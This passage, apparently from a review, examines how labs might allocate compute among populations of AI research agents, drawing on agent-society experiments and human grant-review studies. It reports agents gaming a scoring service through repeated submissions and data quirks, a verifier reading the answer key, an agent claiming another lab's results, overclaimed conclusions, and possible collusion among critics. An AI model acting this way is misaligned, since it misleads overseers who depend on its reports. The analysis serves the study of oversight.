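Accuracy fell to 31.1% when the model had to pick the best of five programs, compared with 20% for a random guess. Zheng and colleagues treat this drop as a serious weakness, but the correlation between the model's ranking and the true one stayed between 0.22 and 0.25 as the list grew from two programs to five. The model seems to have a weak but steady ability to rank programs, and longer lists make picking the best one harder.

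The description of the data affected the model's judgments. It was right 56.7% of the time with the code alone, 59.0% with a table of statistics about the data, and 61.3% with a written account of the same statistics. Zheng and colleagues therefore call the models "rhetorical reasoners". The written account helped here, but it was accurate and a person had checked the statistics behind it. If prose affects the judge more than numbers do, an agent that writes its own account could use it to mislead the judge. An account of the wrong dataset made no difference, and the researchers did not test one that was relevant but misleading.

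They also built the predictor into an agent that drafts ten programs and runs only the most promising. On five scientific tasks, this agent beat 6% more human competitors than the original agent did and reached its best performance about six times as fast. Five tasks with three runs each is a small test, but the result is consistent with that of Foster and colleagues' larger test.

Research ideas are harder to judge than programs. In the study by Si and colleagues, AI ideas were rated above human ideas for expected effectiveness, but below them once researchers had carried the ideas out. The excitement score for AI ideas fell from 5.7 to 3.9 out of 10, while the score for human ideas barely changed (4.4 before and 4.5 after). Overall scores fell from 5.4 to 3.4 for AI ideas and from 4.6 to 4.0 for human ideas.

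The people who carried out the ideas made about three changes per project, all to details of the experiments, and these changes did not cause the fall. In six of the AI projects, they used automatic scoring instead of an expensive study with human participants. One of these proposals had excited reviewers because it promised ratings from native speakers, and a reviewer of the finished project criticized it for not having any. The gap between AI and human ideas remained when Si and colleagues left out all six projects. Still, an allocator could avoid some disappointments by checking the cost of a plan before giving it credit for ambition.

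Most of the fall seems to come from a change in what the reviewers considered. Before execution, they often assumed that the method would work and judged its value on that assumption. After execution, they could see the results and noticed missing comparisons, high compute requirements and methods that worked only in narrow cases. An allocator could counter this by asking reviewers to estimate separately the chance that an idea will work and its value if it does. Once the result is known, the allocator can apply a scoring rule to the probability estimate.

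These findings fit the program judges' better performance. Foster and colleagues' judge compared variations on one program. It had the scores of earlier variations and became more accurate as it received more of them, whereas Si and colleagues' reviewers had only a description of something new.

### Criticism before spending

An allocator can also ask other agents to criticize a proposal before it runs. Gao, Fang and Zitnik (2026), in *AUTOSCIENTISTS*, built a system of nine agents that does this. Three analysts propose experiments on a shared forum, where any agent can object, and the other six run the experiments. The agents divide themselves into teams by research direction and reorganize when progress stops, for example after ten experiments without an improvement.

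Analysts also prioritize experiments if similar changes have had large measured effects or if nobody has explored that direction. The teams keep a list of failed directions. If an improvement is small enough to be noise, the team must confirm it with a second run, using a different random seed, before building on it.

On 24 biomedical machine learning tasks, the team of agents beat an average of 74.4% of public leaderboard entries, and AutoResearch beat 66.1% with the same compute for experiments. The standard errors are 6 to 7 points, partly because the tasks vary widely in difficulty. In a test of language model training, the team reached a target in 34 experiments, while AutoResearch needed 65. The team used more tokens in total, which is reasonable if a lab's experiments cost much more than its agents' discussions.

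To find out what helped, Gao and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time. In the "no comments" version, agents couldn't discuss proposals or results but still shared their records. In the "working alone" version, they shared nothing.

| Task and measure | Full team | No comments | Working alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart-risk prediction for drugs (higher is better) | 0.867 | 0.819 | 0.853 |
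| Communication between cells (higher is better) | 0.924 | 0.908 | 0.435 |
| Drug binding to blood proteins (higher is better) | 0.873 | 0.714 | 0.784 |
| Language model training (lower is better) | 0.9777 | 0.9814 | 0.9833 |

The full team did best on all four tasks, and removing comments hurt most on the blood-protein task. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of criticism before compute is spent, because it also removed comments on finished experiments. On two tasks, agents that shared records without commenting did worse than agents working alone. This could be noise, or shared records could lead agents in the same wrong direction when nobody objects.

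The critics in this system all work toward a better final program. If each agent's compute depended on the outcome, a critic could gain by attacking a rival's good proposal, or by trading approval with an ally as the simulated conference reviewers did. A lab could reduce this risk by using the criticism to choose pilot experiments, then using the measured results to choose which proposal gets the full budget.

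## What happened when populations of research agents shared compute

The nine agents in Gao and colleagues' system all worked on the same program and had no budgets of their own. Research City, a population of agents that Asaria and colleagues run, matches the allocation problem more closely. Several hundred agents there apply for grants from one pool of compute, and model judges choose among the applications.

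### How Research City awards grants

Each applicant is a principal investigator, an agent with a permanent identity, a record of its earlier work and one of three roles. "Mavericks" propose risky work, "followers" extend work that already shows results, and "skeptics" propose replications and stress tests. The investigators belong to labs with different mandates. An investigator that wins a grant directs about a hundred other agents, bringing the population to roughly ten thousand.

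One person acts as mayor. The mayor sets the size of the pool and writes the calls for proposals, but doesn't tell any investigator what to study. A round of funding works like this:

1. The mayor writes a call with a topic, a budget and a time horizon, and chooses which labs receive it.
2. Every investigator in those labs writes either a proposal or a refusal. A refusal is a full document that argues against doing the work.
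3. Three model judges score each proposal separately. One asks only whether the method supports the claim, another whether the work is worth its cost, and another whether it is a bet worth taking.
4. The highest-ranked proposals get grants within the call's budget, and any unspent compute returns to the pool.

Research City's judges score proposals one at a time, which avoids the bias toward first offers that appeared in Microsoft's simulated market. Applicants and judges never exchange messages, so they have no direct way to collude. The refusals may be the most credible documents in the system, because an agent that argues against the work gives up its own chance of a grant.

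Skeptics compete for the same grants as everyone else and never exchange messages with the investigators whose work they check. A proposal to test a claim can win funding whether or not the claim passes the test, so a lab loses no compute if the result is negative. A negative result could still hurt the lab's reputation, depending on what counts as a success in its records.

All three judges rely on the proposal's text, so they are prone to the same weaknesses as the model reviewers in the earlier experiments.

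### A hundred proposals for one small call

Over several calls, labs filed about 150 proposals, and a few tens of them became projects. One small call drew nearly a hundred proposals. Human scientists write fewer proposals because each one takes a lot of work, but that limit disappears when agents can write them routinely.

Reviewing proposals is cheap. A journal run by agents in another project paid less than four cents per review, and at that price three judges could each read a hundred proposals for about $11 in total. The bigger problem is that a lab can submit one idea many times and benefit from the luckiest score. If rewording an idea shifts its score with a standard deviation of 5 points, a lab that submits ten versions can expect the best one to score about 8 points above the idea's average.

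Many of the proposals may also overlap. Asaria and colleagues cite a study in which about 95% of 4,000 ideas from language models were duplicates.

They suggest charging for applications, capping the number per lab, or screening proposals before full review, but haven't tested any of these. On MoltJournal, an experimental preprint server for AI agents, agents earn the right to publish only by writing reviews that an editor judges adequate (Torres, 2026, *No. 036*). A similar requirement in Research City would limit the number of applications, though agents could put only enough effort into their reviews to pass.

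The judge that scores boldness gave proposals about 12 points less out of 100 than the other two judges, whose scores were within a point of each other on average. Either the proposals were timid or the judge was too harsh. Asaria and colleagues note that rewording the judge's instructions and scoring the same proposals again could show which explanation is right. If the panel simply averages the three scores, a constant gap takes 4 points off every proposal and leaves the ranking unchanged. If that judge's scores also varied more than the others', it would have more influence over the ranking.

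Nobody has yet reported whether the panel's scores predict good research. Asaria and colleagues plan to compare them with later reviews of the finished papers, but only for a few tens of projects. With 30 projects, a correlation below about 0.36 would be hard to distinguish from zero. The rejected proposals also have no results to compare with their scores.

### A 30% saving that the labs dispute

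The mayor began with one broad aim, to improve pretraining, the long first stage of training a language model. The labs read the literature and settled on "growth", which means training a small model first and building the larger one from it. One of the first labs to win a grant measured a small gain but did not settle in its paper whether the small model's training should count against the budget. Another lab found that its conclusion about compute depended on how it counted the compute used.

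The mayor sent a later call to every lab. A lab that had not taken part in the early work proposed to rebuild the whole training process and count the small model's training compute toward the grown model's total. It reported that the grown model had 17% lower perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) than the same model trained from scratch. The lab estimated that growing the model reaches the same quality with about 30% less compute. It ran each version three times, and the gap between the two versions was nearly a hundred times larger than the spread among the from-scratch runs.

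Random variation between runs therefore can't explain the gap, but differences in setup might explain why other labs disagree. The lab assembled its own training text, and its from-scratch model scored very differently from the earlier lab's. Several labs that never exchanged messages have tested whether growing a small model still beats training from scratch when the compute used to train the small model is counted, and their answers differed. The mayor has opened another call to settle the question.

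A 30% saving could win a lab a large share of later compute. The dispute is a good sign for the design because other labs could get funding to test the claim instead of building on it.

The labs also published failures. One reported that neither of its two remedies for a demographic bias worked, and another reported that a measurement contradicted the numerical prediction in its own proposal. In a separate test, Asaria and colleagues asked one group for hand-checkable proofs of tighter bounds in a mathematics problem where only computer search had succeeded. The group reported that it found none and explained where each method stalled. A group rewarded for persuasion might have presented something that looked like a proof, though this is only one test.

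In one project, an agent listed the jobs running on the shared cluster, treated another lab's experiment as its own earlier work and cited the results. An allocator that trusted the agent's report would credit the wrong lab, so allocators need a record of who ran each job.

It isn't clear that Research City finds more than a simpler arrangement would. Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared it, at equal compute, to a single planner that assigns tasks or to agents working without institutions. They cite an encouraging precedent with 16 agents. In it, a network with review panels and reputations produced findings that were better and more novel than those of independent agents on the same budget. They also have a commercial interest in the outcome. Their company is rolling out Primus, the software Research City runs on, according to BetaKit's *Transformer Lab wants to automate research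 with new AI tool Primus*.

### Referees that run the code

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a larger study, led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall, that tested what happens after the experiments finish. For twelve weeks, 936 agents from 35 human-run laboratories shared a preprint server and a chat workspace. They wrote 936 studies, most of them on small language models, and kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to the files they came from. The human operators set the budgets and topics, so the agents competed more for attention and publication than for compute.

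In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal in which agents reviewed each other's work. It produced 1,408 reviews for $52.65. When the referees stopped during a credit outage, the agent that edited the journal read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. In one, a program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key. Soon after the editor's warning, another agent audited its own submission, found leaked answers and withdrew it. Without the leak, its accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

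Referees that read only the text did much worse. They caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts, but they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions because those versions discussed the limitation. Across all 32 drafts, they were right about 53% of the time, barely better than guessing. The editor concluded that they "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one". If such referees controlled compute, an agent would gain almost nothing by correcting a flaw and admitting it.

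Their criticisms were still useful as a list of things to check. A guest editor turned 276 of them into scripts and ran the scripts on the original data:

| Referee's label | Criticisms tested | Criticisms that overturned the main conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Major | 156 | 77 (49%) |
| Minor | 120 | 24 (20%) |

A lab that ran only the scripts for major criticisms would find about three quarters of the decisive problems with 57% of the checks. But about half of the major criticisms did not change the conclusion, so an allocator that acted on them without running the scripts would reject a lot of sound work.

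Agents can also check each other's work while it is under way. Lu, Konan and Liu (2026), in *Grow a Research World for AI-Scientists*, used a series of agents to turn 1,000 published papers into research tasks. Each agent reported its progress, and the next one inspected the files and rejected any claims that the files did not support. Agents sent work back for this reason at least once in 37% of the projects. The agents came from several model families. A separate program enforced a limit on each project's GPU time, so no agent could get a larger budget by being persuasive.

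### Correct numbers and unsupported conclusions

Reproducible results can still be overstated. When agents in the 936-agent society recomputed main findings from the saved files, they reproduced every claim they tested. But the journal flagged overclaiming in about three quarters of its submissions. In one case, agents plotted thousands of errors caused by limits on their access to a model and presented them as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

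*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes the same problem in five drafts. A reviewer reran all of them and reproduced their numbers, but four needed major revision. In the most serious case, shuffled inputs changed the result as much as the real ones did. The agent had written a rule in advance for when to qualify its conclusion, but the abstract did not follow it. After the review, the agent conceded that it had not established the effect. A lab could have another program apply such rules, so that the agent doesn't decide whether its own result counts as a success.

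The society in Maier's account also gave negative results the same credit as positive ones. Agents cited both equally often, and only 22.6% of all studies reported support for their main hypothesis. In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents also publicly corrected their own work before publishing it. These signs are promising, but there was no comparison group of agents that earned credit only for positive results.

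Equal credit did not prevent agents from exaggerating negative results. Of 552 abstracts that reported no significant effect, 68% treated this as proof that there was no effect. A small experiment can easily miss a real effect, so an allocator that relied on these abstracts might abandon a good line of research.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) reported that the agents' research was more rigorous than humans'. That advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which had a structured process for replication. Papers from the other 34 laboratories did not differ significantly from human preprints. Two Gemini models produced the ratings, and they only read the papers. All 21 text-only judges that the society tested failed a simple check with scrambled text.

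The evidence on new ideas is stronger. Among papers on continual learning (teaching a model new things without erasing old ones), 90% of the human papers introduced something new, such as a method or a benchmark, compared with 20% of the agents' studies. In 76% of the human papers, the authors proposed a fix that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 11% for the agents. But the comparison favors humans because it included only human papers that major conferences had accepted, and conferences tend to prefer successful new methods.

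### Nine agents and a score to maximize

An allocator could avoid many of these disputes by funding whatever scores best on a test. Wen, Qiu and colleagues tried this at Anthropic in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, using nine agents based on Claude Opus 4.6. The agents worked on training a strong model with often mistaken labels from a weaker one, which resembles humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves.

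Their score was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{method's accuracy}-\text{weak model's accuracy}}{\text{accuracy with correct labels}-\text{weak model's accuracy}}$$

Suppose the weak model is 60% accurate, and the strong model would reach 80% if it trained on correct labels. A PGR of 0.23 would then mean 64.6% accuracy, and a PGR of 0.97 would mean 79.4%.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days at a cost of about $18,000, but they used 800 hours of agent time, many more hours than two people could work in a week.

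The agents sent their predictions to a separate scoring service and never saw the correct answers directly. But they could submit as often as they liked, which let them optimize against the held-out test. They raised their scores without solving the research problem, in ways that included exploiting accidental patterns in the data and keeping the luckiest of many runs. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and when they tried to block some, the agents found others.

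Luck alone can raise a score considerably. If repeated runs of one method vary with a standard deviation of 0.03, the best of 100 runs will score, on average, about 0.075 above the method's true level. Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed around ten over hundreds of hours of work. Under looser limits, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully but still used the same tricks.

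The agents had no need to write persuasive reports, because only the score counted. They gamed the score instead, which even a well-written criticism of the report would not catch.

Some of the improvement was real, since the best method also worked on separate mathematics and coding data. Another method worked on mathematics but failed on coding. Wen and colleagues then tried one of the agents' better methods, which had an original PGR of 0.78, in Anthropic's production system for training models. It gained only half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they didn't adapt it well enough, but also note that the agents' ideas tend to depend on the data and models they were developed on.

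A lab should therefore keep another test that the agents can't query, and use it before scaling up a method. Lu and colleagues hide half of the measures in each of their tasks for this reason. They also trained a small model to propose ideas by rewarding it only for measured results, and its ideas became about as good as those of leading models.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Mathematics has a check that is harder to game. In the programming language Lean, a computer verifies every step of a proof, so a proof with an invalid step fails however well it is written.

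On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 papers with results by an internal model on 372 mathematics problems. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that it withdrew three of them within a day. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog by mathematicians who use Lean, reports that about 45% of the papers came with Lean code, but those three did not. OpenAI withdrew the three because of a sign error.

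A paper's description of its result can be misleading even when the proof has been checked. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One model-written paper, for example, presents a claimed proof of a conjecture open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, so this wasn't deception. But an allocator that rewarded every paper with Lean code would give some of them too much credit.

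Even when the code states a theorem, someone has to confirm that it is the right one. Xena gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks correct but allows all the numbers to be zero, which makes it false. Lean would reject any proof of that version. A formal statement that is easier to prove than the real theorem is more dangerous, because Lean would accept the proof. Reading the statement can also be a lot of work. For one proof about finite groups, the essential definitions take up around 5,600 lines of code.

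OpenAI hardly needed proposals to decide where to spend compute. It gave its model about 4,000 problems, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). The model produced results on roughly 9% of them. An allocator can rely on attempts instead of proposals when each attempt takes little compute and the results can be checked reliably. But proof checkers don't show which theorems are worth proving, and most machine learning experiments have no equivalent check.

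### Paying for results instead of proposals

Research City awards compute before the work begins, whereas Oyama, Sakurai and Kashima (2026) propose in *MACC* to reward agents afterwards. In their design, agents from different organizations work on the same data and post their models, settings and scores to a shared board. Agents can earn rewards for intermediate results as well as final ones. If another agent reproduces a result under the same conditions, both get a reward. The designers would also adjust the reward rule automatically, based on records of how agents behaved under earlier versions.

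This gives agents little reason to write an exciting proposal and good reason to document their work so that others can repeat it. But Oyama and colleagues have not yet run experiments with it.

If a system rewards agents only for successful reproductions, they will avoid checking doubtful results. Suppose an agent spends 4 units on a reproduction and receives 10 if it succeeds. The agent gains on average only if the chance of success is above 40%, so it will leave the least credible claims unchecked. Research City's skeptics don't have this problem, because their funding doesn't depend on whether the claim holds up.

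Oyama and colleagues also warn that agents could submit many fabricated results, or that a submitter and a reproducer could collude. Assigning reproducers at random, as with reviewers, would make collusion harder, and the lab could run the code itself. Instructions to behave well probably wouldn't be enough. Asaria and colleagues cite simulated markets in which enforced rules cut severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while a written ban in the agents' instructions made no reliable difference.

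Rewarding agents after they produce results doesn't remove the need to allocate compute in advance, because somebody has to supply the compute for the first experiment. Independent organizations can use their own machines. In a single lab, the reward for a good result would probably be more compute in the next round, which favors agents that succeeded early, sometimes by luck. The lab could limit this by giving every new line of research a small amount of compute to start with.

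### Where the populations went wrong

| Population | Who or what divided the compute | How others could check the work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research City | Judges that read proposals | Replications by other labs | Unknown whether the judges' scores predict good results |
| The 936-agent society | The human operators of each lab | Code, data and saved results | Unsupported conclusions |
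| Anthropic's nine agents | Researchers, who ran all nine in parallel | A score from a separate service | Gaming of the score |
| OpenAI's mathematics model | OpenAI, which chose the problems | Proof checking for some papers | Some checked statements differ from the main theorem |

Only Research City had agents compete for grants, so these cases can't show which allocation rule works best. They suggest that problems move to whatever the check doesn't cover. Populations with no outside check may be worse off. In *The Station* (2025), a society of agents without set research objectives developed its own culture and metaphysical beliefs, and could slip into collective delusions.

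The most useful controlled comparisons concern how agents choose what to work on. Wen and colleagues gave each agent in a team of nine a different research direction, and ran another team without assigned directions. The team with directions improved faster and reached a higher final score. The directions were deliberately vague, such as an area to explore, and each agent chose its own experiments.

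The researchers sorted the agents' ideas into 11 families and measured their diversity with Shannon entropy:

$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of agents working on family $i$. Nine agents would give 3.17 bits if each worked on a different family, and zero if all worked on the same one. If seven worked on one family and the other two each worked on a separate family, the figure would be about 1 bit. Without assigned directions, the agents soon converged on a few families, such as self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions.

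In earlier, smaller tests, the team gave the agents a large pool of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance, which worked much worse. The ideas clustered around a few approaches, and many that sounded well founded failed in practice. Committing to them beforehand wasted compute that the agents would otherwise have redirected after early bad results. Systems that fund convincing, detailed proposals may therefore produce worse research than those that give agents a vague direction and a budget.

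Visible scores can cause crowding too. In controlled trials in the 936-agent society, agents that could see each other's scores gathered around an early leader instead of exploring. An early lead is partly luck. Suppose nine approaches vary in quality with a standard deviation of 1, and each is tested once, with a random error of the same size. On average, the early leader's true quality will be 1.05 above the mean, while the best approach will be 1.49 above it. If every agent copies the leader, the population may never find a better approach.

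Schmidgall and Moor (2025) found in *AgentRxiv* that agents improved more when they could read earlier reports than when they worked alone, so cutting off communication would sacrifice that benefit. Research City holds conferences at intervals so that labs can develop different approaches before they see who is ahead, but still learn from each other. Anthropic's agents shared findings and code throughout, and the team with assigned directions still stayed diverse.

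## What studies of grant review show about judging proposals

Human funders have asked for decades whether their reviewers' scores predict good research, and researchers have tried to answer this using records of more than a hundred thousand grants. The same question is still open for Research City's judges.

### How often reviewers agree

In 1981 Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon published a study of 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which had funded half of them. They sent the proposals to new reviewers, whose ratings would have changed the decision in a quarter of the cases, compared with half if the decisions had been made by coin toss. They concluded that whether a proposal was funded depended about half on the merits of the proposal and the applicant, and about half on which reviewers it happened to get.

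Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, considers this an exaggeration. The old and new average ratings correlated at 0.60 to 0.66 in each of the three fields, and Harnad argues that counting "reversals" only restates those figures. A quick calculation supports his argument. If scores are normally distributed, a correlation of 0.63 would put about 28% of proposals in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other. Harnad also notes that each average came from only about four reviewers, so more reviewers would have produced fewer reversals.

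A small example shows how much the number of reviewers matters. Suppose proposals vary in quality with a variance of 1, and each reviewer's score contains an independent error with a variance of 3. Only a quarter of the variation in one reviewer's scores then comes from the proposals, so the reliability of a single review is 0.25. Averaging $k$ reviews divides the error variance by $k$, which gives a reliability of

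$$R_k=\frac{1}{1+3/k}$$

If 100 proposals compete for 10 grants, a second panel of the same size would agree with the first on only some of the winners:

| Reviewers per proposal | Reliability | Winners that both panels would pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | About 2 of 10 |
| 3 | 0.50 | About 3 of 10 |
| 9 | 0.75 | About 5 of 10 |

Two random draws would have one winner in common on average.

These numbers are close to those of real funders. For *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026), Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues collected 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders. A single review had a reliability of 0.18 to 0.29, depending on the funder. The three to five reviews that an application typically received had a combined reliability of 0.50 to 0.65. The funders would need 8 to 14 reviewers per application to reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability.

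Correcting for how strict or lenient each reviewer was would reduce disagreement between reviewers by only about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers responded to particular applications. Specialists disagreed with each other about 15% more than other reviewers did, perhaps because they noticed more debatable points.

Model reviewers differ much more in strictness, as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro did at Agents4Science, so calibration should help a lab more than it would help these funders. A lab can also run nine model reviews of every proposal, but the formula assumes that reviewers' errors are independent, and those of nine copies of one model are not.

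Discussion can also make agreement misleading. *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review* (Carnes and Pier, 2017) measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement among individual reviewers was 0.08. After discussion, agreement within panels rose to 0.67, but agreement between panels was −0.05. The members of each panel had persuaded one another, but different panels had not moved toward the same answer. A lab that lets its model reviewers confer should therefore test them by giving the same proposals to a separate panel.

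### Agreement about the best proposals

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) recreated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. The reviewers' scores and written comments showed no agreement about the applications' quality. Reviewers also differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score.

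But NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee show why this matters in *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*. They analyzed 72 applications to another biomedical program, each with three reviewers. For the full set, the estimated reliability of a single review was about 0.4. When they kept only the applications with the best scores, the estimates dropped and were sometimes exactly zero.

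The example above shows the same effect. If all the proposals are good, their quality might have a variance of 0.1 instead of 1. The reviewers' errors are as large as before, so the reliability of a single review falls from 0.25 to about 0.03. The reviewers will then seem to be guessing, even if they can recognize a bad proposal.

*The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* reports a similar pattern in pairs of reviewers. They agreed on whether an application deserved funding in 81% to 82% of the weaker cases, but only 33% to 35% of the top-scoring ones. Their scores were further apart for the weaker applications, but this rarely affected the verdict, because an application that one reviewer calls fair and another calls deficient fails either way.

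Pier and colleagues' result is a problem for an allocator that can fund only a few of many good proposals, though it is not evidence that peer review is arbitrary in general. Erosheva and colleagues suggest that reviewers first score every proposal and then compare only the best. It isn't clear how well people would make that comparison, since the reviewers in these studies were scoring proposals on a scale meant for the full range of proposals.

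### Do the scores predict results?

Reviewers could agree and still be wrong, so researchers have also compared scores with what the funded projects produced. The most favorable evidence comes from a 2015 analysis of 137,215 grants that NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008. NIH gives each application a percentile score, and lower is better. A score about 10 points worse was associated with 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents.

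Those figures compare grants from the same year and review committee, and they adjust for the applicant's publications, earlier grants and institution. Adjusting for earlier grants was partly meant to remove the effect of skill at writing proposals, and it barely changed the figures. This is some evidence that the reviewers responded to more than good writing, although past success is a crude measure of how persuasive a proposal is.

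Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the same data and came to a much less favorable conclusion. They kept the 102,740 grants with a percentile score of 20 or better, because NIH now seldom funds anything below that. Within this group:

- The score explained about 1% of the variation in citations.
- Its AUC was 0.54, barely better than the 0.5 of random guessing.
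- If NIH had used the scores to fund only half of these grants, one that later ranked in the more cited half would have had a 58% chance of funding.
- Of the 1,987 grants with a score of zero, the best possible, 17% produced no citations at all.

Both analyses can be right. A one-point difference in percentile score corresponded to about 10 citations on average, which is easy to detect in a sample of 100,000. But citations varied so much among grants with the same score that this difference was little help in choosing between two grants. Grants with scores of 2 or better earned significantly more citations than the rest, but neighboring scores from 3 to 20 were indistinguishable.

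Looking only at the top fifth of proposals also weakens any correlation. If scores and results both follow a normal distribution and have a correlation of 0.5 across all proposals, the correlation within the top fifth is about 0.26. Fang and colleagues' figure corresponds to a correlation of about 0.09. Under the same assumptions, that implies a correlation of only about 0.19 across all proposals, so the narrow range doesn't fully explain the weak result. Measuring results by citations may explain part of the rest, because citations are very unevenly distributed and depend heavily on luck.

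Citations are also partly a measure of attention. A researcher who can sell a proposal to reviewers can probably sell a paper to readers, so a score that rewarded only salesmanship might still predict citations. Fang and colleagues mention another problem: citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while funding became more competitive. Newer grants therefore had both better scores and more citations, which could create a correlation even if the reviewers had no insight. (The 2015 analysis avoided this by comparing grants from the same year.)

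A lab should not judge its reviewers by how often other agents cite the work they approved, because it can use better measures, such as whether a result holds up in a rerun or a held-out test.

### When reviewers disagree about an unusual idea

Funders usually average their reviewers' scores. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023), in *Choose Your Moments*, point out that averaging works against novel ideas, which are less likely to get high ratings from everyone. Suppose three reviewers each give a conventional proposal 7 out of 10, and give an unusual one 10, 8 and 2. The conventional proposal wins with an average of 7, compared with 6.7, even though two of the three reviewers preferred the unusual one.

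Peng, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science*, cite several earlier studies in which reviewers tended to reject novel proposals. They measured the novelty of applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark, by how rarely other work had cited the same combinations of journals. In their data, more novel applications were neither more nor less likely to get funding. This measure can miss a new idea built on familiar sources, and an agent that knew about it could raise its novelty score by adding unusual references.

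The average review score is a poor guide for a lab that will scale up only its best result, because one breakthrough can make up for several failures. The lab could also record the spread of the scores and run pilots of proposals that reviewers disagree about. But if the reviewers are all copies of one model, they may all reject an unusual idea for the same reason, and the spread will not help the lab find it.

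### A few more promotional words

Peng and colleagues counted how often 139 promotional words, such as "groundbreaking," "unique" and "transformative," appeared in 13,520 applications to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, 2,649 to NIH and 561 to NSF. In a typical application, about one word in a hundred was promotional. At the foundation, the estimated chance of funding rose from 11% for applications with the fewest promotional words to 21% for those with the most, after adjusting for the applicant's record and the type of grant.

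That range makes the effect look larger than it is for most applicants. *Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) studied more than 11,000 biomedical applications to the foundation and NIH. At NIH, promotional words made up 0.93% of the funded applications and 0.89% of the rejected ones, a difference of two words in a 5,000-word proposal. At the foundation, the study's adjusted estimate is that an applicant whose use of promotional words was one standard deviation above average would have about a 20% chance of funding instead of 17%. The two studies share most of their authors and draw on the same funders, so they don't independently confirm each other.

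Reviewers may be swayed by hype, or applicants may use these words when they have something worth promoting. Peng and colleagues favor the second explanation because applications with more promotional words also scored higher on their measure of novelty, and those that were funded led to more papers, in journals with higher average citation rates. Some words on the list also describe real features of a project, so an applicant might call a team "experienced" or a method "reproducible" simply because it is true.

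One problem with this reading is that novel applications didn't do better, although they should have if promotional words helped by drawing attention to novelty. Editors and referees may also respond to promotional language, so we can't assume the journal measure is independent of salesmanship. Younger applicants also used more of this language, as did applicants who asked for more money.

Peng and colleagues ran an experiment in which they replaced the promotional words with neutral synonyms. An algorithm rated most of the neutral versions as less positive, which is close to what the definition of promotional words implies. No reviewers judged these versions, so it is unknown whether the same reviewers would have funded fewer of them.

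The favorable reading is even less convincing for research agents. A person's confidence may come from knowledge that didn't fit into the proposal, and a person who oversells risks their reputation. The agents in Kanke's study showed little ability to rank their own experiments, so their confidence probably contains little information. Their tone depends largely on their training and instructions.

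A lab can also run the missing experiment itself by giving model reviewers two versions of each proposal, identical except for the promotional words, and funding the proposals without regard to the scores. If the promotional versions score higher but their scores predict the results no better, the reviewers are responding to persuasion.

### When a model writes the application

Applicants can now use AI to write fluent, confident prose for almost nothing. Chemistry World's *UKRI opens up grant proposal data to explore using AI* reports that applications to UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public funder, have grown by more than 80% in seven years, while the number of grants has halved. If both figures cover the same programs, the success rate has fallen by more than 70%. AI can't have caused all of that fall, because applications began rising before ChatGPT existed and the funder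 also cut the number of grants.

Several researchers have looked for traces of AI in the text of grant applications. *LLM Signals in Funded Grants* (Naser, 2026) analyzed 221,425 abstracts from NSF, NIH and the UK funder. All of them came from successful applications, so they can't show whether AI helped anyone win funding.

Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, also studied rejected applications. They combined about 1,600 proposals to NSF and 4,100 to NIH, provided by two large US universities, with public records of 131,000 awards. They estimated how much of each abstract a model had written or edited from its word choice. AI use rose sharply from 2023, but unevenly. Many abstracts showed almost no sign of it, while in another large group it affected about 10% to 15% of the sentences.

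The researchers then compared each scientist's proposals with the same scientist's other proposals. The figures below compare heavy AI use (the 75th percentile) with light use (the 25th):

| Outcome | NSF | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| Distinctiveness of funded projects | About 5 percentile points lower | About 4 percentile points lower |
| Chance of funding | No clear difference | About 4 percentage points higher |
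| Publications from funded projects | No clear difference | About 5% more |

"Distinctiveness" measures how much an abstract differs from those the same agency funded a year earlier. To check whether AI had only made the wording more alike, Qian and colleagues had a model rewrite abstracts from 2021. The rewriting barely changed their distinctiveness, which suggests that the newer proposals had become more alike in substance. The additional NIH publications were not among the most highly cited.

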